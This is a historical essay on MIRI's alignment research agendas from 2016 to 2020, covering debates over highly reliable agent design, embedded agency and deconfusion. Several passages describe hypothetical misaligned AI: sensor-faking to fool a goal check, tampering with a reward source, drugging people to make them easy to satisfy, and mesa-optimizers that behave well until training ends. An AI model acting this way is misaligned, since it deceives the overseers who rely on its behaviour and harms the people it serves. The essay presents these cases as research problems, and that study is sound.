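For the tank problem, Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees like those of an existing framework called KWIK ("Knows What It Knows"). In its simplest form, the learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is right. It answers only when all the hypotheses that still fit the evidence agree, so it never gives a wrong answer. Otherwise it asks a person. Each question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so a learner with 20 hypotheses asks at most 19 questions. Nobody knew of an efficient version for models as complex as neural networks, and the guarantee fails if none of the hypotheses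 is right.

Environmental goals were the machine learning version of the diamond problem. Suppose the goal is to put a sandwich in a room. The programmers find a state of the system's world-model, g, in which there certainly is one, and score any other state s by its similarity to g:

U(s) = −‖φ(s) − φ(g)‖²

Here φ turns a state into a short list of numbers. If φ keeps whatever helps to predict future observations, a printed photograph of a sandwich scores badly, because moving the camera would reveal the fake. But the system could instead connect its sensors to a simulated room that always looks right, and φ might then give the simulated and real rooms the same description. Taylor and colleagues suggested allowing φ to change only slowly. The description just before the system enters the simulation is far from φ(g), so the description just after would have to be far from it too. They had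 not yet formalised or tested the idea.

Taylor's own proposal for mild optimization was the quantilizer, which picks at random from, say, the best 1 per cent of the actions in some ordinary range. It is at most 100 times as likely to take any given action as a random choice from the whole range, so if a random choice does 0.001 units of damage on average, the quantilizer does at most 0.1 on average. Bostrom had suggested a system that accepts any plan that is good enough, but the first such plan it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible. The quantilizer needs a range of actions in which random choices are safe and the top 1 per cent still do the job, and such a range is hard to define.

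Impact measures had a similar gap. One proposal penalised a system for the difference between the world it expects if it acts and the world it expects if it does nothing. A system that had built a house could lower its penalty by keeping the owner out, because the owner's use of the house would add to that difference.

Amodei, Chris Olah and others had just published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which covers some of the same problems. MIRI explained that *Concrete Problems* started with the long-term problems closest to current systems, whereas agent foundations started with the problems people understood least. Taylor's agenda fell between the two. Critch later pointed out, in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), that Taylor's agenda does not directly address AI systems that serve several parties.

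### Why the second agenda faded

MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* reported that senior staff now expected general AI sooner and thought it more likely to resemble current machine learning. Taylor's agenda assumed such a future. Yet MIRI reduced its work on the agenda that year, and the researchers responsible moved to other projects. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) still called the problems highly important, but described them as "less obviously tractable" than MIRI's other work.

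MIRI's scores for its own progress point the same way. It rated the largest result in each area from 1, for limited progress, to 5, for sizable progress:

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 | 2 | 1 |

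MIRI classified most of the machine learning agenda under the last two areas. The scores partly reflect the hours spent on each area, but MIRI had forecast a 3 for error tolerance in both 2015 and 2016 and scored a 1 both times. The work closest to human values and correction had gone worse than MIRI expected, and the pure theory better. In 2017 MIRI turned to new lines of research that it mostly kept private, partly to avoid speeding up the arrival of general AI.

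### Open Philanthropy's review

Open Philanthropy considered a grant to MIRI in 2016 and found MIRI's research hard to evaluate, so it arranged a review of five papers or results from 2015 and 2016 that MIRI considered among its best. All five belonged to agent foundations, so the review did not cover the machine learning agenda. The reviewers were seven computer science professors, a graduate student and Open Philanthropy's technical advisers.

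They tentatively concluded that the work had little potential to reduce the risks from advanced AI compared with other technical research. According to a published summary of the grant, the advisers agreed that the work was unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. But some reviewers thought that a 2015 paper by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar was novel and impressive, and some advisers thought that versions of MIRI's approach could have significant value.

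Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations". It credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early, and thought its research might improve. The grant was for both agendas, and MIRI (2016) called it the largest it had received.

A commenter on the EA Forum later questioned the choice of advisers, noting that all four (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach based on it. Another reader replied that nobody outside MIRI knew its work better than Christiano, who had begun by pursuing MIRI's approach. The first commenter listed others who knew the work, including Demski and Armstrong. The objection weakens the advisers' comparison of MIRI's approach with their own, but it does not explain why the outside professors were also unenthusiastic.

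In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI a much larger grant than its first, $3.75 million over three years (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017*). Open Philanthropy explained that it had kept the first grant small partly because it had made few grants in the field, and a large one might have looked like a stronger endorsement than it intended. It had since made more grants in the field and received a very positive review of logical induction from a well-regarded machine learning researcher, although it remained sceptical of MIRI's research overall. In 2019 it added $2,652,500 over two years and saw the main advantages and drawbacks much as before.

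### Dewey's case against highly reliable agent design

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017, before the larger grant. It covered only highly reliable agent design (HRAD), the largest part of the 2014 agenda. He and his colleagues had spent more than 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for this work. Since none of the detailed versions persuaded them or seemed to capture MIRI's views, he used a simpler one:

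1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and people will be unable to intervene in many such systems once they are capable enough.
2. Without a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and make decisions, its designers will probably make many mistakes.
3. Even minor mistakes are likely to make the system catastrophically misaligned.
4. Designers who lack such an account are therefore likely to cause a catastrophe, and should first work out what they are doing.

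This argument relies on the general value of basic science rather than on any particular failure. Dewey noted that scientists who felt confused by a gap in their theories, such as Einstein and Turing, had often discovered important truths. He agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory were unsatisfying, mostly in the ways MIRI said, and that people should worry about any advanced system whose designers could not explain why it was aligned. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that explanation.

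His main reason was the lack of a precedent. HRAD aimed at a set of axioms that would completely describe some part of good reasoning, and Dewey had found no case in which such a description had helped anyone predict, explain or repair a real AI system. AIXI and Solomonoff induction were the nearest examples, and neither seemed to have been useful for this. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired them, but MIRI was claiming much more than inspiration. Someone could describe a neural network that predicts its inputs as an approximation of Solomonoff induction without learning anything about how the network works or fails. He thought that if the approach was going to work on advanced systems, some early results should already work on current ones, especially if the two were similar. An attempt to apply them was the thing most likely to change his mind.

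Kaj Sotala suggested temporal logic as a partial precedent. Programmers often use it to state exact requirements for software in which several processes share data, such as "a process that asks for a resource will eventually get it". The logic does not describe the whole program, but it helps them avoid certain errors. It is a good example of useful axioms, although it comes from software that people write by hand.

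Dewey put the chance that HRAD would apply to advanced AI at about 25 per cent, then lowered his estimate further because few AI researchers advocated it. He thought that if HRAD matured and little other alignment research took place, it would have about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build aligned systems. MIRI's unusual style and its distance from universities might explain some of the indifference. But researchers had taken up other topics that MIRI had proposed, such as corrigibility and value specification, and the outside reviewers had mostly described the HRAD papers accurately. It troubled Dewey that few philosophers had adopted MIRI's decision theory, which he believed was a significant advance, because this showed him that experts could neglect good work. He had no similar evidence that AI researchers were neglecting HRAD.

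Events since 2017 support Dewey's doubt that HRAD would apply. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and logical induction, MIRI's most admired result, remains theoretical. There is less evidence on whether the designers of those networks understand them well enough to make them safe.

### Learning to reason from people

Other research led Dewey to lower his estimate to about 10 per cent. He was 75 per cent confident that it was more promising to train systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve. Such a system could make a very harmful decision only through a series of steps that people had endorsed. It could learn people's rules of thumb and sanity checks as well as their formal methods, so its designers would not have to settle every question about reasoning beforehand. It could also check with people when it was in an unfamiliar situation or might do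 serious harm.

Dewey took much of this from Christiano, who by then worked at OpenAI. Christiano argued that a system needs "only the vaguest understanding of humans" to guess that its user would not approve of being killed. He pictured the correct interpretation of human preferences as the centre of a massive crater. A system that starts anywhere in the crater asks its users what to do and does not manipulate them, and their answers bring it closer to the centre.

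Yudkowsky's warning about leaving out a single human value applied to an agent with a fixed goal, whereas Christiano's system keeps asking what people want. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether training can make a very capable system corrigible and keep it that way.

Christiano also responded to the worry that such a system could never surpass its teachers. A person can spend an hour on a task and train an AI to do it in milliseconds. That AI can then spend an hour on a harder task and train its own successor, and so on. By his account, he gave his approach about an even chance of working, while MIRI thought it obviously would not.

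Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory, thought it too early to call Christiano's approach more promising than MIRI's, because far fewer people had criticised it. He asked whether a system whose human supervisor disapproved of a dangerous but effective technique might lose to rivals whose owners did not care about the danger. Christiano replied that his proposals were easier to criticise than MIRI's because he was already writing code for them. He also expected MIRI to meet many of the same problems eventually, since Solomonoff induction, for example, can be unreliable in much the same way as machine learning.

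Learning from people did become central to the field. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists learning from feedback as one of four main areas of alignment research, which supports Dewey's judgement that the approach suited the systems people would build. The evidence about safety is mixed. The survey also reports manipulation and deception by advanced systems, but developers have mostly trained models on people's judgements of their answers, a weaker method than getting approval for every step of reasoning.

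### Soares's reply

Soares thought Dewey's summary was decent but made MIRI sound too worried about tiny errors. He did not expect a general AI's code to be free of bugs, and he did not expect a proof that it was safe. He was concerned about early design choices that look small but later make a system very hard to align. The designers of the programming language C made a similar choice in the early 1970s, when they decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the beginning. That decision was still causing security flaws decades later.

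He also thought that a serious flaw would most often produce a system that didn't work. The next most likely result was a system that its developers could easily see was misaligned but could not fix in a reasonable time, rather than the sudden catastrophe in Dewey's version. Dewey expected failures in early systems to reveal any need for deeper theory. If he was wrong about how systems would fail, those failures might reveal the need too late for anyone to develop the theory.

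Soares explained that any system that reasons realistically about the physical world must handle logical uncertainty, and that MIRI's work on it was not aimed at preventing one concrete failure. He expected that understanding how a system handles it would help designers direct the system's thinking towards the right problems, and that this understanding would be hard to improvise late in a project.

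Dewey was puzzled, because Soares had also said that MIRI often focused on kinds of failure that were easy to foresee. A further reply from MIRI's side listed some: a system may push towards extreme solutions, its goal may match the intended one only while it is weak, and it may benefit from misleading its programmers. MIRI expected a better understanding of reasoning to help with all of these together. This position is consistent but hard to test, because no single failure would show whether the theory had been needed.

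Soares said that AIXI had had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used. As precedents, he again pointed to theorists such as Shannon and Pearl, and he hoped that a theory of logical uncertainty would be as useful as Bayesian probability is in machine learning. Bayesian probability is a better precedent than AIXI for theory that guides practice. But Dewey had asked for a case in which a complete description of an AI system had made a system safer, and Soares did not offer one.

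### Taylor's distinction

Taylor had already made a more specific argument for HRAD, which came out of conversations with the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt and with Soares. MIRI's *February 2017 Newsletter* (2017) announced it. She distinguished top-level reasoning, which a system does with methods its designers understand, from subsystem reasoning, which those methods produce and the designers do not understand in detail. In AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, the top level includes a search through possible moves and the procedure that trains the neural networks. The subsystem reasoning is what happens inside a trained network when it suggests a move.

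Taylor's argument concerned consequentialist reasoning, in which a system predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses between them:

1. The first AI systems powerful enough to decide humanity's future will be good at consequentialist reasoning.
2. Ordinary AI development will not produce this kind of reasoning at the top level.
3. It will therefore appear in subsystems.
4. Reasoning that appears there will probably come with a more or less random goal, which will conflict with human interests.
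5. Ordinary AI development therefore leads to catastrophe.

Taylor saw four ways to avoid the conclusion. People could do the consequentialist reasoning themselves and use AI only as a tool, though this might be much less effective. They could hope that top-level reasoning would stay dominant, as it seemed to in AlphaGo. They could learn to align a system whose best reasoning was in a subsystem, which was Christiano's programme. Or they could discover a simple core of good reasoning and build AI around it, which was the purpose of HRAD. She acknowledged that nobody had a clean argument that decision theory and MIRI's other topics were the right way to look for this core. MIRI had chosen them mostly by intuition. She added that even a system with good top-level reasoning would still need the right goal.

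Soares clarified in his comments that he did not believe people had to understand good reasoning before they could build a very capable AI. If he had believed this, he would have been less worried, because nobody could then build a dangerous system without the understanding needed to align it.

Another commenter agreed that subsystems would become more capable than the top level, but expected them to contain a collection of improvised tricks with no short description. If so, designers might never find a simple core to build around.

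Deep learning has since developed much as Taylor predicted in the second and third steps, in that developers can explain only part of what a large network learns to do. The fourth step is still disputed. Deceptive behaviour in a trained model shows that training can go wrong, but not that the model has a stable goal of its own, let alone a random one.

In 2017 Taylor, Sam Eisenstat and Scott Garrabrant were studying how the same danger could arise in MIRI's own idealised models. Some of the short programs that Solomonoff induction favours might simulate worlds with intelligent inhabitants. The inhabitants could predict the reasoner's observations correctly for a long time to win its trust, then make false predictions to influence its actions. MIRI made this kind of problem a separate research category, called subsystem alignment.

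## Embedded agency and deconfusion, 2018

Subsystem alignment first appeared as a heading in the plan that MIRI published in March 2018. Scott Garrabrant had taken over from Soares the job of forecasting each year's progress, and he sorted the older problems afresh. MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) lists where they went:

| Area in 2018 | Problems it took over |
|---|---|
| Decision theory | Decision theory |
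| Embedded world-models | Logical uncertainty, naturalized induction, ontology identification |
| Robust delegation | Most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance (including corrigibility) and value learning |
| Subsystem alignment | None |

A fifth heading, "other", covered any further work on the machine learning agenda. Value learning, one of the three main challenges in 2014, now shared a heading with an agent's trust in its successors. MIRI admitted that this merger made its old forecasts look more accurate than they were. For 2016 it had expected progress on value learning and error tolerance but little on Vingean reflection. The opposite happened, so the mistakes nearly cancelled out. In 2017 Vingean reflection scored 4 out of 5 against a forecast of 1, while value specification scored 1.

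### The player and the robot

The four areas come from one idea, which Abram Demski and Garrabrant explained in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to images. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about his own brain, because nothing in the game can change it.

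Emmy is a robot who is part of the world she wants to change. She has no controller for acting on that world, and no clear line separates her from it. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot store a complete description of it. She can examine and rewrite herself. She is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and those parts can break or work against her.

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is like Alexei. It considers every world that a computer could simulate, but no computer could run AIXI itself, so it could not exist in any of the worlds it considers. Demski and Garrabrant called such agents dualistic, and wanted to understand Emmy as well as they already understood Alexei. The 2014 agenda had made the same criticism of AIXI, but only to motivate one of its topics, whereas *Embedded Agency* organises every topic around it. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness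 Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, later tried to state AIXI's alleged failures exactly and prove that they occur, mainly for a version that predicts its own actions as well as its observations.

In decision theory, Alexei can imagine each button press and choose the best. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the world, which causes the trouble with counterfactuals in the five-and-ten problem. She could sometimes act at random to learn what each action leads to, but she might learn the wrong lesson. Suppose she applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read her code. The interviewer can't predict a random theft and may overlook it, in which case she learns that stealing is a good choice. If her policy were to steal, she would never get the job.

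Demski and Garrabrant used a card game to show the appeal of updateless decision theory. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his honest probability, p, that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, showing it costs her nothing, while hiding it costs her 25 cents. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever her card is high. That policy costs her 50 cents on average, while never showing her card costs 25 cents. An updateless agent therefore hides its card even when it can see that the card is low. But the theory requires an agent to plan its response to every situation in advance, and an agent smaller than its world will meet situations it never imagined.

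This leads to the problem of embedded world-models. Most theories of learning assume that the truth is among the learner's hypotheses. Some guarantees hold without that assumption. If a learner gives a hypothesis a starting weight of one eighth and updates by Bayes' rule, its total log loss is at most three bits more than that hypothesis's, because log₂ 8 = 3. But the learner may switch between wrong hypotheses forever, and its estimates of hidden causes may be poor.

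An agent's model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagined someone mapping the route of a road under construction, whose builders will read the map and build the road somewhere else, so no map can be right. Rock-paper-scissors leads to the same paradox if each player can predict the other, and game theorists avoid it by having both players choose each move at random with probability one third. In 2015 Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano generalised this solution with reflective oracles. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device, and answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Agents with such a device can reason about one another as they would about anything else, but they still need unlimited computing power.

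### Delegation and its traps

Emmy's future self is another part of the world to her, so keeping her own goals as she learns is the same problem as building a successor that shares them. Demski and Garrabrant called this problem robust delegation. People who build an AI smarter than themselves face it too. The AI also faces it, because helping people might be like helping a toddler, whose wishes conflict and who will seem to want almost anything if asked in the right way.

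Values enter the theory here through Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once somebody uses it as a target. *Embedded Agency* describes four ways this happens:

- Regressional: the measure contains noise. Suppose it randomly adds or subtracts 10 from a quality that varies by about 1. A candidate with a quality of 1 may measure 11 and beat a candidate with a quality of 1.5 that measures −8.5. Someone who knows how the noise works can correct for it.
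- Extremal: the relationship breaks down at the extremes. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but a person nearly nine feet tall may hardly be able to walk.
- Causal: the measure goes along with the goal but does not cause it. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Adversarial: something intelligent manipulates the measure.

An agent that maximises a reward signal will try to control the source of that signal, even if the source is a box built to work out the right rewards. In 2011 Daniel Dewey had proposed an agent that scores each plan with the box as it is now, instead of predicting the box's later output. This agent has no reason to tamper with the box, because the current box gives tampering a low score, much as Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people. Demski and Garrabrant found it striking that one change removed a problem that many patches had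 failed to fix.

But the box must still contain the right goal. If the agent has to learn the goal from people, it may change the people. For example, it could give them a drug that makes them want only the drug, which would make them easy to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant wanted "stable pointers" to human values, or ways to refer to what people value without rewarding the agent for changing it. Nobody knew how to build one. Finding one is part of specifying values, even though *Embedded Agency* describes it as a problem about agents.

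### Parts with goals of their own

Agents also delegate work inside themselves. An agent that builds houses may set up a part that works on stairs, and a part that optimized only the stairs could ruin the house. The agent's designers can guard against this if they know the part exists, but subsystem alignment is mostly about parts nobody intended.

Such parts can arise when designers do not know how to solve a problem and instead search a large collection of programs for one that can. Training a neural network is one such search. The program it finds may itself search for ways to achieve some goal. Demski and Garrabrant called this kind of program a mesa-optimizer, "mesa" being the opposite of "meta". Its goal need only produce good results in the cases the designers check. If the program understood its situation, it might behave well until training ended and then pursue its own goal.

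Demski and Garrabrant used a simple model to show why testing might not catch this. Suppose a safe program prints only 1s, a single 0 is a catastrophe, and nobody can read the code. Some programs print a very long run of 1s before their first 0. To be certain that a program is safe, a tester would have to watch at least as many 1s as the longest such run among programs of the same length. That number is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. Averaging over all programs of that length hardly helps. The model assumes that the tester knows nothing about how the program works, so it is an argument for understanding programs, but it does not show that MIRI's kind of theory would supply the understanding.

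This was the newest part of the agenda, and it soon became a separate research subject. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2018) announced a paper on it by Evan Hubinger, Garrabrant and three others, which came out in 2019 as *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

### Thinking without talking nonsense

Demski and Garrabrant put off the question of why anyone should work on these puzzles. Soares answered it in MIRI's November 2018 update, which he wrote with other staff. He used the word "deconfusion" for work that lets people think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave infinity as an example. At ten, he had wondered how eight plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides. The best mathematicians of 1700 were no less confused. By twenty he could think clearly about infinity, although he was not as good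 a mathematician as they were, because he could learn the better concepts that Georg Cantor and others had since worked out.

His other main example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday discovered many of its phenomena by intuition, but could communicate what he knew only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and put the same knowledge into a few equations, which other physicists could then build on. Soares thought the study of AI risk had developed similarly. In 1998 even serious people said things like "we could just unplug it", but twenty years later a fourteen-year-old could avoid those mistakes by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

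Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, said that without the concept of deconfusion, MIRI's efforts would strike her as "mostly inane". The concept explains why MIRI was so excited about logical induction, an algorithm that nobody would ever use. According to Soares, the interesting part was having a theory of how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical claims, not the algorithm itself. Nobody had been able to write down any such theory a few years earlier.

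Soares thought that the alignment problem was still at Faraday's stage. Deep Blue and AlphaGo would be no threat even on an enormous computer, partly because they reason about a board and not about the world. Some of the danger therefore seems to begin when a system reasons about the real world, but Soares could not say what that means. If it meant that the system's list of possibilities includes the true one, it would exclude ancient hunter-gatherers, who reasoned well without any idea of physical laws. It may mean that the system has a small model of the whole of reality, but then it is unclear why a hunter's picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such a model and a chessboard does not. Soares suspected that these questions were themselves confused. He wrote that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle", and that nobody could yet precisely name the alignment problem.

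He argued that this ignorance was dangerous because it would not stop anyone from building a powerful AI. Natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding what it was doing, by favouring whatever spread more genes. Yet humans do not aim to spread their genes. They want ice cream and video games, and they use birth control. Developers who train a large system to score well on some target might likewise get a system that pursues something else.

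The LessWrong commenter John_Maxwell thought that MIRI was confusing itself here by using "optimisation" for two things. In machine learning, to optimise is to find the input that gives a mathematical function its highest or lowest value. MIRI also used the word for an agent changing the world to suit its preferences. Natural selection and training both produce programs that score well, but those programs are not necessarily agents with preferences. Human beings show that such agents can arise but not how often, and the argument for danger requires them to be common. Demski and Garrabrant had acknowledged in *Embedded Agency* that "optimisation" was ambiguous, and had defined it as computational work to find something that scores highly by some standard.

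### Choosing a target and reaching it

Yudkowsky made the case for deconfusion in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a dialogue set in a world where, as MIRI's update describes it, people want to land on the Moon but don't yet have Newtonian mechanics or calculus. Engineers there can build rockets but cannot work out where to point them. Researchers study how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth forever, a problem they call "tiling positions". The problem looks irrelevant to reaching the Moon, as tiling agents looked irrelevant to AI, but someone who could not solve it would not understand rockets either.

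MIRI had used the same analogy in an earlier essay, *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, to distinguish this work from specifying values. The essay compares deciding what a powerful AI should do, which was the purpose of coherent extrapolated volition, to choosing a landing site on the Moon. It compares alignment, in this sense, to getting a rocket there, and even a perfect map of the Moon does not help with that if no one can predict where the rocket will go.

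The evolution argument sharpens the distinction between specifying a goal and producing a system that pursues it. Suppose natural selection had the perfectly specified goal of spreading genes. It selected persistently for that goal and still produced minds that wanted other things. Similarly, designers might write down human values without a mistake, train a system on them, and get a system that pursues something else. To prevent this, they would have to know what it is for a system to have a goal and which features of training determine that goal. On this view, nobody can yet state a good goal for an AI, because "goal", "optimise" and "aim" are not yet defined precisely enough to say what a system with that goal would be like.

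This is the best reason MIRI gave for putting theory before values. The 2014 agenda had left the order open, since good goals and a reliable agent are each useless without the other. The evolution argument is that stating the goal correctly would not by itself produce an agent that has it. But the two tasks overlap more than the rocket analogy suggests. A landing site stays where it is while engineers work on the rocket, but an AI may change the people whose values it is meant to serve, as in the drug example. The analogy also relies on the reader knowing that Newton's laws exist and are simple, and nobody knows whether there are similar laws of goals and minds.

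Deconfusion was largely a new name for an argument MIRI had already made. The 2014 agenda had illustrated the idea by comparing Poe and Shannon on chess. Demski and Garrabrant described their list of problems as "largely a refactoring" of that agenda and thought the difference was one of attitude. In their view, Soares and Fallenstein had listed things that would be valuable to understand about aligning AI, while they were following their own curiosity about "a central mystery." They expected curiosity to have practical advantages, since it encourages researchers to recheck their assumptions instead of building on whatever is at hand.

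MIRI had also changed its standard of success. The 2014 agenda had promised results that would make aligned systems easier to design. In 2018 Soares wrote that solutions were not meant to tell anyone directly how to build such a system. Demski and Garrabrant added that they did not picture a future AI causing a disaster because it was "bad at counterfactuals". MIRI was now more candid about the gap between proving theorems and building a machine. The change also made its research harder to judge, because a theory that no engineer ever used no longer counted as a failure.

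### Experiments behind closed doors

Soares said that the new research, which MIRI had begun to describe in 2017, was another attack on the same confusions, this time with software. It grew out of ideas that Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and he had developed separately. In broad terms, MIRI wanted to:

- find a new basis for optimisation that people could understand and direct from the start, as an alternative to gradient descent, the method of small repeated adjustments that trains neural networks;
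- work out which parts of thinking can be made transparent, without returning to the hand-written rules of older AI;
- run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet put into a computer program.

Much of the code was in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares did not expect the new methods to compete with ordinary machine learning any time soon at tasks such as sorting pictures of cats. Charlie Steiner, a LessWrong commenter, doubted that any choice of method would make a cat-recognising program easy to understand, because the task itself is complicated.

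Agent foundations had required a rare kind of mathematician, but MIRI thought good engineers could contribute to the new work. Its spending rose from $2.1 million in 2017 to about $3.5 million in 2018, and it expected to spend about $4.8 million in 2019. It hired Edward Kmett, a Haskell developer, and continued to recruit for agent foundations, but much more slowly. MIRI gave up the new directions two years later.

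Outsiders learned little about the details because MIRI had made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside the institute unless somebody decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular benefit to safety. The main worry was that a theory of how to direct AI might also help people build more powerful AI. Soares gave interval arithmetic as an example of a result that was safe to publish. It replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, so that the user knows how large the error can be, which makes computers more trustworthy but no faster. His other example was probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat by itself but guided the people who invented programs that can. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of result it would find.

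Soares also thought publication got in the way of thinking. Researchers tended to avoid ideas whose possible consequences worried them, and they reported thinking more freely in rooms and at retreats where everyone had agreed to share nothing. Writing for outsiders took time, and few of them seemed to benefit. He compared MIRI's unfinished ideas to Faraday's notebooks, which most scientists could ignore until Maxwell had condensed them.

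He conceded that the policy would have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit researchers and judge their ability, would get less outside criticism, and would give donors less information. *On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger 2018) linked to the update on LessWrong, where readers mostly sympathised. Ben Pace called the policy very bad for building a research field but sensible for an institute that cared only about making progress itself. A student planning a dissertation on how to limit an agent's impact said it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's unpublished insights.

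The policy fits the theory of deconfusion, since half-formed ideas are of little use to others, but it removed the main way for outsiders to find out whether MIRI was becoming less confused. By Soares's account, the evidence for progress consisted mostly of abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. He said that MIRI's researchers had long-term models of which short-term achievements would indicate progress, but he did not publish them. The examples of infinity and electromagnetism do not show how to judge unfinished work, because everyone can now see that Cantor and Maxwell were right, while a research group in the middle of its work needs another way to tell whether its ideas are becoming clearer or only more familiar.

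### Is there a theory to find?

Critics and supporters also disagreed about what the research was supposed to produce. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four cases for highly reliable agent design (HRAD):

| Case | What the research should achieve | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Some help with AI safety | It may speed up AI more than it helps safety |
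| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, with or without an exact theory | Other research also clears up confusion, and rough ideas may be too weak to help |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one advanced agent that people understand | No such theory exists, or it would be too costly to use |
| Prediction | A theory that roughly predicts what any agent will do | The same |

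Only the first case does not imply that this research should have priority. Wei Dai defended decision theory on those grounds, although he had stopped working on it, partly because it might hasten advanced AI. Rice and Manheim found that people at MIRI had mostly argued for deconfusion, and that Demski also thought it would one day be possible to build agents "from the ground up". They found nobody at MIRI who argued for prediction, though some critics seemed to assume that this was MIRI's aim. The independent researcher John Wentworth did pursue it, and compared the theory he wanted to statistical mechanics, which adds nothing in principle to the laws of particles but makes it practical to predict how a gas behaves.

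The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise for people to build much on them. Rice and Manheim define a precise theory as one that people can build on through at least two levels of abstraction. For example, someone might use a theory of reasoning to design a learning method, then use that method to predict how a trained system will behave. An imprecise theory, like a good analogy, supports one step at most. If Shah was right, people could not build on clearer concepts far enough to apply them to real AI systems.

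In September 2018 Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, named the disagreement "realism about rationality". He thought that intelligence was probably more like evolutionary fitness than momentum, and that MIRI's research assumed the opposite. Physicists can define momentum in an equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can calculate an organism's fitness without describing the whole organism and its surroundings.

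Demski denied that his work relied on this assumption. He did not believe in a true rationality or a true decision theory. He worked on agent foundations because he was still confused, and because safety research seemed fairly hopeless while people were so confused about what agents are. According to *Something like realism about rationality*, a page on Rice's wiki, people disagree even about what the disagreement is. Ngo later came to hold something close to the view he had criticised.

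Biology does not clearly favour either side. Darwin's theory removed a great deal of confusion without a formula for fitness, which supports Demski's claim that deconfusion does not need an exact theory. But altering organisms reliably required more than Darwin's theory, and MIRI hoped that its concepts would help people build something that had to work.

Others doubted that safety should wait for such concepts. *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) calls the embedded agency agenda "highly speculative", because it would make the risks easier to manage only after new breakthroughs on old puzzles about self-reference. The paper instead adds a safety layer, based on Armstrong's indifference methods, that lets people make an agent switch itself off. MIRI replied to such proposals that engineers would still not understand the agent underneath. Soares expected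 that an advanced AI would remain too opaque to align even if existing systems became much more robust.

Much of the case depends on that expectation. Rice and Manheim wrote that for HRAD to deserve priority, AI safety has to matter, at least one of the three stronger cases has to succeed, and research on making machine learning safe has to be unlikely to succeed. Someone could therefore accept everything MIRI said about Emmy and still prefer to work on neural networks. MIRI's staff were pessimistic about that alternative, but neither *Embedded Agency* nor the November update defended this pessimism at length.

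## The end of the programme and how it has been judged, 2019 to 2026

The private research that MIRI announced in 2018 lasted two more years. In December 2019 MIRI described its progress as steady but its concrete results as disappointing, and a year later it changed course. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", since neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was unsure whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. He argued that alignment researchers were working to a deadline, so they should drop slow work for projects that might still influence the first general AI systems. MIRI spent a little over $7.4 million in 2020, about three and a half times as much as in 2017.

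Agent foundations was a separate programme, and MIRI continued it on a smaller scale. MIRI's two favourite pieces of public work from 2020 both took up problems from *Embedded Agency*. One was Garrabrant's theory of Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame is a table whose rows are the things an agent could do, whose columns are the things the rest of the world could do, and whose cells are the results. If a man can take an umbrella or leave it, and the day can be wet or dry, the table has two rows and two columns. Counting the man and his wife as a single agent would give a different table of the same world. The boundary between agent and environment is therefore one way of dividing up a situation, whereas older models assumed a fixed boundary.

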